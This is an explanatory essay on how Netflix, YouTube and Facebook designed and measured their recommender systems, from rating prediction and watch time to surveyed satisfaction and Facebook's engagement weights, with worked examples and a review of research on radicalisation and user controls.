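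Suppose Joan is that viewer, and Ravi is more generous, usually giving 0.2 stars more than average. The second film is *Dumb and Dumber*, which in this example usually gets 0.2 stars less than average. The vectors are also invented, and have two numbers each. A film's first number runs from escapist (negative) to serious (positive), and its second measures how romantic it is. *Titanic* has (0.5, 1.0) and *Dumb and Dumber* has (−1.0, 0.5). Joan's tastes are (0.8, 0.2), so she likes serious films and has a slight liking for romance. Ravi's are (−0.6, −0.2). The product of a viewer's vector and a film's vector is their first numbers multiplied together, plus their second numbers multiplied together.

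| User and film | Average | Film bias | User bias | Product of the vectors | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan, *Titanic* | 3.7 | +0.5 | −0.3 | 0.4 + 0.2 = +0.6 | 4.5 |
| Joan, *Dumb and Dumber* | 3.7 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7 | 2.5 |
| Ravi, *Titanic* | 3.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5 | 3.9 |
| Ravi, *Dumb and Dumber* | 3.7 | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0.6 − 0.1 = +0.5 | 4.2 |

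Only the product can put the films in a different order for Ravi. A user bias raises or lowers all of one person's predictions equally, so without the product the model would rank *Titanic* first for both viewers.

The software learns these vectors from the known ratings, starting with arbitrary numbers and adjusting them after each error. If Joan gives *Titanic* five stars, the prediction was half a star too low. With a step size of 0.1 and the biases held fixed, her vector moves to (0.825, 0.25) and the film's to (0.54, 1.01), which raises the prediction to about 4.6. The software repeats this over all the ratings many times. It also penalises large numbers in the vectors so that it doesn't just memorise the few ratings it has for some users.

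People can often recognise what the resulting dimensions represent. In the Netflix data, the strongest dimension had lowbrow comedies and horror films at one end and serious films with strong female leads at the other. The next ran from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones. Koren and colleagues also let the biases and tastes change over time, since someone who once gave an average film four stars may now give it three.

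### From stars to viewing

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), both Netflix executives, explain in *The Netflix Recommender System* why the company lost interest in predicting star ratings. When Netflix posted DVDs, a rating was the main sign that a customer had watched the film. Once it streamed films, it could record what people watched, when, on what device and how intensively, and which recommendations they ignored. According to *Movie recommendations and the time-shifted self*, a post on the blog kottke.org, Netflix never implemented the algorithm that won its rating-prediction contest, partly because streaming had changed its business. But in 2015 it was still using some algorithms from the contest to predict ratings.

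Viewing needs different mathematics, because it doesn't come with a scale from dislike to like. Three researchers, two of them from the winning team, had worked on this while the contest was still running. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, used records from about 300,000 set-top boxes of a digital television service, which was not Netflix. They split each observation into a preference and a confidence. The preference is 1 if the user watched the programme and 0 if not. The confidence is

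*c* = 1 + *α* × *amount watched*

where an amount of 1 means one complete viewing. They found that *α* = 40 worked well. A programme that Joan never watched then has a confidence of 1, one she watched 70% of has 29, and one she watched twice has 81. The software looks for user and programme vectors whose product is close to the preference, and it multiplies each squared error by the confidence. A mistake about the programme she watched twice therefore costs 81 times as much as an equal mistake about one she never watched. Unwatched programmes have to stay in the calculation because most of the evidence of dislike is there, although Joan may simply not have heard of them.

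Hu and colleagues treated the amount of viewing as confidence instead of strength of liking because a person may watch a favourite film once but watch a series they merely quite like every week. They trained their models on four weeks of viewing and tested how near the top of its list each model put the programmes that people newly watched in the following week. A random list would put them 50% of the way down on average, and a list of the most popular programmes put them 16.5% of the way down. With 100 dimensions, the figure was 13.4% for a model that treated the amount as strength of liking, 10.5% for one that used only whether a person had watched a programme, and 8.6% for the full method.

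The researchers also had to account for televisions that people had left on, so they halved the weight of the third programme after a change of channel and gave the fifth almost no weight. This correction was a sensible guess about what viewers meant.

The method still doesn't distinguish admiration from habit. If Joan watches one film that moves her deeply and another because it was at the top of the screen, each counts as a yes with a confidence of 41. If she plays a familiar sitcom ten times while cooking, the confidence for that yes rises to 401. Star ratings could have separated the three cases, at least for people who rated what they watched. Hu and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their test, which rewards predicting what people will watch, while a recommender system should help people find things they would otherwise have missed.

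### Retention as the goal

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt say that Netflix changes its recommendations mainly to improve retention. In 2015 all its revenue came from monthly fees, and members could cancel at any time. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt therefore considered maximising revenue "fairly equivalent" to maximising the value members got from the service. They estimated that personalisation and recommendations together saved the company more than $1 billion a year, mostly by reducing cancellations, but they didn't publish the calculation.

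This is a stronger argument than an advertising company could make for minutes watched, because a member has to decide, in effect, that another month is worth paying for. Still, some people forget to cancel, and others stay for one series or for their children. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also report that much of the monthly loss of subscribers came from failed payments rather than a decision to leave.

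Retention is also hard to use. So few members cancel that even a very good change may hardly affect the rate. If half the members in an experiment stay, Netflix needs about 2 million people in each group to detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points. It therefore also measures viewing time, which correlates strongly with retention, and runs its A/B tests for two to six months, much longer than the usual week or two. When a test shows better retention without more viewing, staff tend to suspect chance and repeat the test, and the gain usually disappears. This caution is reasonable, but a change that made members happier while they watched less would also face extra scrutiny.

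A series with sixty hour-long episodes can produce thirty or forty times as many hours of viewing as a film. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt concede that counting hours gives far too much credit to long series, while counting the different titles watched may give too much to films.

They also distrust what members say they want. Members ask for as much choice as possible, but Netflix found that a few compelling options work better. A typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of looking. In one test, the company compared two lists of titles similar to the political drama *House of Cards*. People often thought the list with the original British version looked more relevant, but the list that gave more weight to popularity did better.

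Netflix has since added a cheaper subscription with adverts, so the fee is no longer its only revenue. This tier had 94 million monthly users in May 2025, according to the trade site AI CERTs. Extra viewing by these users can bring in money directly, as it does on YouTube.

### What personalisation adds

The best evidence that personalised recommendations have some value comes from Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*. They analysed the viewing of about 2 million American Netflix users over 35 days in early 2025, when about 7,000 titles were available. The effect of recommendations is hard to measure because Netflix recommends titles to people who would probably like them anyway, and who might have watched them without the recommendation.

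Their model treats each day as a choice between one title and watching nothing. A title's appeal to a user is the product of two vectors, as in matrix factorisation, plus a bonus if Netflix recommended it. The bonus depends on the title and how prominently it appeared on the homepage. The model estimates a user's current tastes from the sequence of titles they have watched. To separate the bonus from taste, the researchers relied on the small random variations that Netflix adds to its recommendations to learn from them. They assumed that, among users who were similar in the system's data, the remaining differences in what Netflix showed them were effectively random.

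The researchers checked the model against a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, Netflix showed some categories of title more often and others less. The model's predictions of where the lost viewing would go, whether to particular other titles or to not watching at all, had a correlation of 0.86 with the experiment's results.

They then simulated replacing Netflix's system with three simpler ones. Engagement here means the probability that a user watches something on a given day. Concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of every title's squared share of viewing, which rises when fewer titles account for most viewing.

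| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that Netflix's system produces more viewing than a popularity list, matrix factorisation or random titles would, and that it spreads viewing much more widely than the first two. Random titles would spread viewing slightly more, but produce much less engagement. Netflix estimates internally that the 4% gain over matrix factorisation is worth a lot of money.

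They also asked why a user who gets a recommendation is so much more likely to watch the title than an average user who doesn't. About 51% of the gap exists because Netflix picks people who were more likely to watch it anyway. Another 7% is the effect that showing the title would have on anyone, and 42% comes from the chosen people responding more strongly than others would. They call this last effect targeting, and it is greatest for moderately popular titles. The most popular titles need little help from recommendations, and the most obscure may be too niche to target well. In Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026), Aridor said the main beneficiaries are "middle-tier titles" with strong niches. Children's titles also gain more than others, and television series slightly more than films.

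The paper's main strengths are the scale of its data and an experiment against which to check the model. But five of its six authors worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, the sixth was a paid contractor, and outsiders can't rerun the analysis. The experiment changed what people saw about as much as Netflix's routine tests do. A homepage of random titles would be a far bigger change, so the 16% figure depends more on the model. The matrix factorisation was a plain, untuned version, which could make the newer system look better. On the other hand, the simulation assumes that users would keep trusting recommendations that had got worse, so the true losses could be larger.

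None of these figures measures how much better off viewers are, and the researchers decline to make precise claims about that. A recommendation can raise viewing by telling people about a title they will love or by making a tolerable one easy to choose, and the model uses a single bonus for both effects. The researchers expect better retention to reflect some benefit to members. But an evening that Joan enjoys and one that she regrets both count as a day with a viewing, and the moreish content in Kleinberg and colleagues' model could lead to many evenings she regrets.

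### Current models and the values they favour

Netflix has been moving from many specialised models towards one large model whose learning the others can use. Feng (2025), in *One model to rule recommendations*, a talk about this work, describes a central model that learns from members' interaction histories and passes what it learns to the systems that choose rows and titles. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and it is trained to predict a member's next interactions much as a chatbot's model is trained to predict the next words. ZenML's *Foundation Model for Large-Scale Personalized Recommendation*, a summary of Netflix's work, puts the training data at hundreds of billions of interactions, thousands of times the number of ratings in the Netflix Prize. In 2026 Netflix also described GenRec, an experimental ranker that is built from an open-source language model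 and takes viewing histories as text.

These models can find much subtler patterns than two-number vectors, but they still learn mainly from what people did. Netflix engineers Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) write in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* that clicks and engagement may not fully capture long-term satisfaction. So they score recommendations by a combination of members' later actions, chosen because it seems to go along with lasting satisfaction.

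This goal mostly favours the values of a good shop. Netflix wants members to find something quickly, enjoy it and come back, and its system helps moderately popular titles find an audience they wouldn't get from a list of hits. Under this goal, an evening spent away from the screen counts for nothing, and a demanding film that few people finish but some remember for years counts for little. In *What Does Netflix's Algorithm Want?*, a column in *Filmmaker* magazine, Schoenbrun (2016) called Gomez-Uribe and Hunt's paper "fairly troubling" for anyone who cares about film as an art form. This is a critic's judgement, which the engagement figures can't confirm or refute.

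Variety is a value here too, but the concentration index measures it across the whole audience. If Joan watched only crime documentaries and Ravi only comedies, viewing across the catalogue could still look diverse, even though neither tried anything new.

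## YouTube: from clicks to watch time to surveyed satisfaction

YouTube relied first on clicks, then on minutes watched, and now also asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. This is roughly the reverse of Netflix, which started with star ratings and moved to records of viewing. Much of what outsiders know about YouTube's reasons for these changes comes from the company itself, especially a 2021 blog post by Cristos Goodrow, an engineer who had by then worked on its recommendation system for more than a decade.

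### Clicks, then minutes

In 2008, YouTube ranked videos by popularity on a single "Trending" page, so a person who only watched cooking videos got the day's sport and music. The company then began matching videos to individuals, with clicks as its main evidence of interest. But a viewer has to click before seeing the video, so a click mostly measures the appeal of the title and thumbnail image. Goodrow describes a tennis fan looking for footage of a Wimbledon match who keeps clicking on promising thumbnails and finding somebody talking about the match instead. Each of these clicks counts as a success even though the viewer is disappointed, which gives uploaders a reason to make misleading thumbnails.

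YouTube added watch time to its recommendation system in 2012, so twenty minutes spent watching highlights now counted for far more than a few seconds of bedroom commentary. Views immediately fell by 20%. The company also set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day, which it said in 2017 it had reached.

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, give two explanations for the change. One is that watch time is a better sign that viewers found a video worthwhile. The other is that watch time leads to adverts much more directly than clicks do, and YouTube was then trying to make advertising profitable on a large scale. Both can be true. The fall in views shows that YouTube was willing to sacrifice a prominent metric, but it doesn't settle which explanation is right, because a company that sells adverts can profit from fewer, longer views even if, as is usual, a separate system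 chooses the adverts. Semafor puts YouTube's 2025 revenue at roughly $62 billion.

The two explanations would lead to different recommendations for Joan when she wants to mend a puncture. A three-minute guide may be all she needs, but a rambling twenty-minute one keeps her watching longer and leaves more room for adverts.

### How the 2016 system estimated watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes the system YouTube used to optimize for watch time. It had the usual two stages, a quick search for candidates and a slower ranking. According to a summary in The Morning Paper (*Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations*, 2016), the models had about a billion parameters and learned from hundreds of billions of examples.

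The first stage predicts which video a person will watch next. It represents each video as a vector and averages the vectors of everything the person has watched. It does the same with the words they have searched for, and adds facts such as their location. A neural network turns these into one vector for the person, and the system looks up the few hundred videos that match it best. Engineers got better results by training the network to predict the next video than by training it to predict one hidden at random from the middle of someone's history. The order matters because people watch series in sequence, and they often discover a genre of music through its most popular artists before moving on to obscure ones.

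Training on old data also made the model favour old videos, although viewers like new ones. The engineers addressed this by giving the model the age of each training example as an input, then setting the age to zero when it made recommendations.

The second stage estimates expected watch time, meaning the average number of minutes that one showing of a video will produce, where a showing that nobody clicks on counts as zero. Ordinary logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, would estimate the odds of a click, which are the clicked showings divided by the unclicked ones. YouTube's engineers gave each clicked showing a weight equal to the time the person watched, and each unclicked showing a weight of one. Suppose a video has *N* showings, *k* clicks and a total watch time of *T*. The odds that the model learns are then

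*T*/(*N* − *k*) = (*T*/*N*) × 1/(1 − *k*/*N*)

The first factor, *T*/*N*, is the expected watch time. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* explains that the second factor is close to 1 as long as few people click, so the odds are a good approximation of expected watch time. Here are three invented videos, each with 1,000 showings.

| | Clicks | Minutes per click | Total minutes | Learned odds | Minutes per showing |
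|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.056 | 0.05 |
| Short guide, watched to the end | 40 | 3 | 120 | 0.125 | 0.12 |
| Forty-minute video, abandoned early | 40 | 6 | 240 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The video with the misleading thumbnail ranks first by clicks but last by expected watch time, which is what YouTube wanted. But expected watch time also scores the long video that everyone abandoned twice as high as the short guide that everyone finished. The learned odds also become a worse approximation of expected watch time as the click rate rises. If half of the people who saw a video clicked on it, the learned odds would be double its true expected watch time.

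### Several predictions and one score

Goodrow concedes that "not all watchtime is equal", giving the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. By 2019, YouTube also predicted signs of satisfaction when choosing videos to show beside the one a person was watching. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that predicted, for each candidate video, "engagement" behaviours, such as clicking and watching, and "satisfaction" behaviours, such as pressing like, giving a rating or dismissing the recommendation.

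A single network can get worse at each of these tasks when they have little in common. The engineers therefore added several smaller networks, called experts, and let the model learn how much to rely on each one when predicting each behaviour. It could then use a different mixture of experts to predict a click than to predict a rating. In a live test, a version with eight experts raised watching time by 0.45% and a satisfaction score from user surveys by 3.07%. Much of the gain in satisfaction came from using a bigger model, since a model without experts that needed the same amount of computation raised the score by 1.89%.

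The team also corrected for viewers' tendency to click on whatever is at the top of the list. A small side network learned how much a video's position and the viewer's device affected the response, and the system left position out when it made new recommendations. This raised the engagement measure by 0.24%, while two other methods made almost no difference.

The system weighted its predictions and multiplied them together to get one score. Staff tuned the weights by hand, so they decided how much a video's expected rating counted relative to its expected watch time. The paper gives neither the weights nor the exact formula, but in a weighted product the weights are usually exponents. Suppose the model expects Joan to watch Video A for six minutes and give it 2.5 stars, and to watch Video B for four minutes and give it 4.5. With a weight of 1 on minutes and 0.5 on stars, A scores about 9.5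 and B about 8.5, so A ranks higher. If both weights are 1, A scores 15 and B scores 18, so B ranks higher.

### A few viewers' stars, predicted for everyone

In its surveys, YouTube asks viewers to give a video they have watched one to five stars, and to explain high or low ratings. It counts time spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives the video four or five stars. As is usual with such surveys, a model trained on the answers predicts how other viewers would respond. Engineers keep some answers out of the training data and check the predictions against them.

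Goodrow doesn't give the response rate. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that people clicked on fewer than 2% of its satisfaction questionnaires. A rate that low matters if pleased and displeased viewers aren't equally likely to answer. Suppose 10,000 people watch a video and half of them like it. If 3% of the pleased viewers answer and 1% of the others do, YouTube gets 150 good ratings and 50 bad ones, and three-quarters of the audience appears to have liked the video. The answers held back to test the model have the same bias, so the model could pass the test and still be wrong about the audience. Engineers can correct for differences they can see, such as age, but not for a difference in mood between people who otherwise look alike.

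The timing of the survey question also matters. A star rating given soon after a video describes only that video, and Joan could honestly give four stars to each of ten videos and still regret the evening. Predicting her ratings more accurately wouldn't fix this, because the model would still be predicting answers to the same question. And however good the survey becomes, YouTube still has to decide how much weight to give it in the ranking score.

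Still, surveying even a small number of people adds information that watch time alone can't provide. A survey can distinguish tennis highlights that someone loved from a documentary they sat through waiting for it to improve.

YouTube's public explanations of its recommendations now centre on satisfaction. In 2025, its head of growth and discovery, Todd Beaupré, said the company wanted to know how viewers "feel about the time they're spending", Search Engine Journal reported. In a September 2026 interview summarised by PPC Land, he described the objective as long-term value to the user, judged by whether people come back and feel that YouTube delivered value. He said the weights given to different signals vary between people, and for the same person at different times. Watch time may matter more on a television, and a like or dislike more on a phone, where the button is easier to press.

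This makes it harder for outsiders to say what YouTube is optimising, because there may be no single list of weights to publish. But staff still decide what the weights should achieve. Another employee conducted the interview on YouTube's own channel, and it came with no supporting data. In public, the company still prefers to measure itself in hours. YouTube (2026) boasts in its chief executive's letter for 2026 that it has been first in American streaming watch time for nearly three years, and that Shorts, its short vertical videos, get 200 billion views a day.

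Beaupré also denied that YouTube pushes people towards longer videos, saying that people get them because they want them when watching on televisions. That may be right, but PPC Land points out that YouTube also redesigned its home page in 2025 to give more space to Shorts, and that nobody outside the company can separate what viewers wanted from what the layout encouraged.

### Extreme videos and the "rabbit hole"

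On some subjects, YouTube overrules both watch time and satisfaction. Goodrow says a viewer may be very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat, but the company still doesn't want to recommend them. Human evaluators rate a sample of videos and channels on matters such as accuracy, expertise and reputation, and a model uses their ratings to score the rest. YouTube promotes news that scores as "authoritative" and demotes "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. The company deliberately embedded this value in its recommendations, and doing so doesn't always reduce viewing. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months.

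YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019, after critics accused it of leading people down a "rabbit hole" of ever more extreme material. The best-known version of the charge came from the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci in 2018. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* recounts that after Tufekci watched videos of Donald Trump, YouTube suggested videos of white supremacists and Holocaust deniers, and after she watched videos of Bernie Sanders, it suggested left-wing conspiracy theories. Observations like these show that the system made such suggestions, but not how often or how many people followed them.

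*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of the larger studies that came next. Ribeiro and colleagues traced nearly 6 million people who had commented on 349 channels. Commenters on moderately radical channels were more likely to comment later on "alt-right" ones, the most extreme group in the study. YouTube's channel recommendations also led from the moderately radical channels to the alt-right ones, though not directly from mainstream news to the alt-right. Comments can't show whether people moved because of the recommendations or because their own views were changing.

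In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon and colleagues (2023) used automated accounts to exclude the influence of human taste. They gave each account a political leaning, followed a trail of recommendations, and scored the slant of each video from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right). The average score moved along the trail from −0.75 to −0.79 for the most left-wing accounts and from +0.77 to +0.79 for the most right-wing. The recommendations matched the accounts' politics closely but hardly became more extreme. The scores are rough because they depend on the politics of the Twitter users who shared each video.

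In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues combined a survey with browsing records to find out what people actually watch. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 Americans let a browser extension record the pages they visited and the recommendations YouTube showed them. The researchers used expert lists of 290 extremist channels and 322 "alternative" ones, a broad group that included Joe Rogan's. A small minority of participants did most of the viewing of these channels, and they tended to have expressed high levels of racial resentment or hostility to women. Most of the sample had answered questions about these attitudes in earlier surveys in 2018. The frequent viewers often subscribed to the channels already or arrived through links on other sites. Among people who didn't subscribe to any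 of these channels, only 3% watched one of their videos because of a recommendation.

This is good evidence that recommendations weren't recruiting viewers en masse in late 2020. We can infer little from it about earlier years, and some viewers may have acquired their views before YouTube changed its system. Chen and colleagues call their figures a lower bound because they had no complete list of anyone's subscriptions, and a browser extension can't record what people watch in the phone or television app.

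Subscribing to a channel also prompts YouTube to recommend more of its videos. In the 2026 interview, Beaupré said people most often watch videos from their subscribed channels through the suggestions beside another video. The recommender system could therefore keep showing a channel's videos to its subscribers even if it rarely finds the channel new viewers.

Liu, Hu and colleagues tested whether slanted recommendations change opinions. They built a site resembling YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people, on gun control and the minimum wage. In three experiments, participants watched a first video and then repeatedly chose from four suggestions. For some participants, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the suggestions were evenly split. The fourth experiment assigned people to a sequence of videos that either stayed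 equally extreme or became more so. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and for how long, but had no detectable effect on political attitudes.

Random assignment makes this the strongest test of cause and effect, but each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes. The test would also miss a rare effect, because if recommendations radicalised one viewer in a thousand, only about nine participants would have been susceptible.

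The research isn't unanimous. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* found that six of seven studies on extremist material implicated the recommender system. In one, viewers could get from anti-extremist videos to extremist ones in two clicks. But such a path can exist even if few people ever take it. Overall, the evidence suggests that YouTube did recommend extreme videos, mostly to people already inclined to watch them, and that a general slide into extremism is unlikely, at least since 2019.

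### Do the buttons work?

YouTube gives viewers controls for rejecting unwanted recommendations. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested these controls in 140 runs with automated accounts, and 139 of the runs worked. Each account watched 40 videos on one political or anti-religious topic, and that topic then filled an average of between 20% and 37% of the top ten places on the homepage. The account then repeated one action up to 40 times, such as pressing "Not interested" on a recommended video.

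Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, based *Does This Button Work?* on data that 22,722 volunteers shared about their use of YouTube. *Meager and inadequate*, the quantitative part of the project, describes a randomised experiment in which an extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to each video. Depending on the participant's group, pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, or none. The researchers counted later recommendations that closely resembled the rejected video. The results for real users below come from Engadget's report.

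| Action | Automated accounts: fall in homepage recommendations on the topic | Real users: unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 88% | 11% |
| Remove from watch history | 77% | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | 49% | 43% |
| Dislike a watched video | 45% | 12% |

The gap for "Not interested" is very large, but the tests measured different things. The automated accounts did nothing but press the button repeatedly on one topic, while real people kept watching videos, perhaps including some similar to those they had rejected. Forty deletions could also erase an automated account's entire viewing history, which few people would do. Liu, Wu and Resnick used only five accounts for each combination of topic and action, so each of those results is based on about 50 homepage recommendations.

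In both studies, the controls worked less well beside a video than on the homepage. Liu, Wu and Resnick found no significant effect beside a video. Mozilla suggests that YouTube can rely more on the current video there, and so gives less weight to past feedback.

Mozilla called the controls inadequate, which seems fair for someone trying to avoid distressing videos. But by Mozilla's measure, the problem was small even without them. Among people whose button sent no feedback, about 2.3% of later recommendations were too similar to a rejected video. "Don't recommend channel" would reduce that from 23 per thousand recommendations to about 13, and "Not interested" would reduce it to about 20.

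Many people don't know the buttons exist. In a survey of American adults by Liu, Wu and Resnick, about 44% had never heard of "Not interested" and only 35% knew about "Don't recommend channel", though 94% knew about the dislike button. Mozilla's more visible button roughly doubled the feedback people gave, a result that was statistically clear once the researchers left out the heaviest users of the controls. In June 2026, according to PPC Land, YouTube replaced the dislike button on Shorts with a heart.

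## Facebook's News Feed: weighting reactions, comments and shares

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed, the scrolling list of posts where people spend most of their time on the site, would favour "meaningful social interactions". Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed at the time, said in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (2018) that the aim was to make the feed more about connecting with people and less about consuming media alone. Companies rarely name a social value as the goal of a recommender system. To rank posts by this one, Facebook had to decide how many likes a comment was worth, and internal documents that became public in 2021 include the weights it chose.

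### Why Facebook changed the feed

Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018) reported that the new feed would put posts from friends and family first and show fewer unpaid posts from publishers and brands. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to get more out of it.

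The company also had a commercial reason, which it publicised less. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, reports that comments, likes and reshares fell throughout 2017. Personal posts had been declining for years. Staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook, which earned nearly all its money from advertising. They never fully worked out why engagement was falling, but suspected that professional videos were crowding out posts by ordinary people.

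In an internal training video, an employee said that Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. These two reasons support the same decision as long as conversations are pleasant, but not when a bitter argument produces more comments than a friendly chat.

### Friendship in points

Facebook's staff had little more than a month to turn the goal into a metric, which they called MSI. Metz's CNN article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* uses a December 2017 note to describe how they did it. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about how. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw resharing as an interaction between the sharer and the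 sharer's friends.

The staff also looked at experiments in which some posts got a few more likes and others a few more comments. They used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. The weights therefore partly reflect what gets people to post, which is different from what they find meaningful.

These were the main weights for the first half of 2018:

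| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction (love, haha, wow, sad or angry) | 5 |
| Reshare with no added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different words or similar units of text. A photo or video could also make a message or reshare significant. Facebook could then multiply the total points by 0.5 if the people interacting were connected only by belonging to the same group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers. It used the points to measure the feed's performance and arranged the feed to produce as many points as possible.

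Suppose Joan's feed again has two candidate posts, a friend's holiday photograph and a stranger's complaint about cyclists. The response counts below are invented, but the weights are Facebook's. The photograph's responses come from friends, so they have a multiplier of 1, and the complaint's come from strangers.

| | Likes | Reactions | Plain reshares | Significant comments | Points | Points after multiplier |
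|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 60 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 220 | 220 |
| Complaint about cyclists | 10 | 20 | 6 | 30 | 1,040 | 312 |

The complaint scores higher than the photograph, even though it gets 66 responses and the photograph gets 72. The discount for strangers removes 70% of the complaint's points, but it still scores higher as long as it has at least 20 long comments. A five-word insult adds as many points as a five-word condolence, because the formula measures a comment's length and not its tone.

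The discount for strangers reflected what people had said in the survey. The 30 points for a comment rested on a weaker inference, that an interaction is meaningful if it takes effort. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society told CNN that Facebook's research looked quite limited, because the note didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Facebook replied that it had tested three versions before launch, and that the change was not a "sea change", because the feed had already considered likes, comments and shares.

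### What researchers and political parties reported

Hagey and Horwitz report that the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful and trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt their feeds had got worse.

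That autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. One BuzzFeed article, about things that almost all white people are guilty of saying, had attracted 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But in November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. This correlation doesn't show that one caused the other, since an inflammatory article could attract both clicks and angry comments.

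Political parties made a similar complaint. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team thought the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks got the most engagement, and parties in Taiwan and India told the researchers similar things. The Polish figure is the team's own estimate, and parties might want to blame Facebook for their own negativity. But the admission is unflattering, and parties in several countries described the same incentive.

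The best evidence of cause and effect comes from Facebook's own tests of "downstream MSI", a part of the formula that raised a post's position if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. In early tests on posts about politics and health, reducing this boost reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted the change for those subjects in the spring of 2020. An employee then proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

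By then, the metric for meaningful social interactions (MSI) had become one of the company's measures of growth. An undated Facebook planning document for an experiment in removing the downstream boost from all posts gives MSI and sessions (visits to the app) as examples of the "core growth metrics" for judging the results. The company would also rely less on MSI when it hurt growth. In April 2018, staff found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by September Facebook was adding more video to feeds in 11 countries. In early 2019, Metz reports, the ranking team decided that optimising for MSI no longer increased sessions effectively.

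This evidence doesn't show how much angrier Facebook made whole societies. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, pointed out that some partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That doesn't contradict the narrower finding that the formula rewarded some divisive and false posts.

### The price of an angry face

Starting in 2017, Facebook counted every emoji reaction as five likes. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article based on the same leak, explains that choosing an emoji took an extra step, so staff saw it as a sign that the post had made a stronger impression. The angry face was also ambiguous. Zuckerberg once publicly encouraged a user to press it to show dislike, although doing so would bring more posts of the same kind.

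Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Some staff wanted to give angry reactions less weight. Others objected that anger is a core human emotion, and that protest movements against corrupt governments may depend on it. A proposal to weight emotions differently failed at the last minute that year, and a colleague later attributed the outcome to caution. Treating all emotions alike kept the extra points for anger, though it may have looked like the neutral choice.

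| Date | Weight of an angry reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 |

When Facebook cut the weight of the anger reaction to zero, it raised love and sad to two likes each. Metz quotes a planning document in which staff had consulted the communications team on whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". Facebook's data scientists found that after the change users saw less misinformation and less disturbing and violent content, while their activity stayed the same. Some of the improvement may have come from other changes made at about the same time, such as no longer counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each.

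Angry reactions were a small share of all reactions. According to a 2020 document, people used the angry emoji 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion for love and 63 billion for like. At equal weights, love contributed about 26 times as many points as anger. Raising the value of all the emojis mostly rewarded affection, and the harm came from a small set of posts that drew concentrated anger. Comments also added to these posts' scores. In the example above, removing all the points for angry reactions lowers the complaint's score from 312 to 282, which is still higher than the photograph's.

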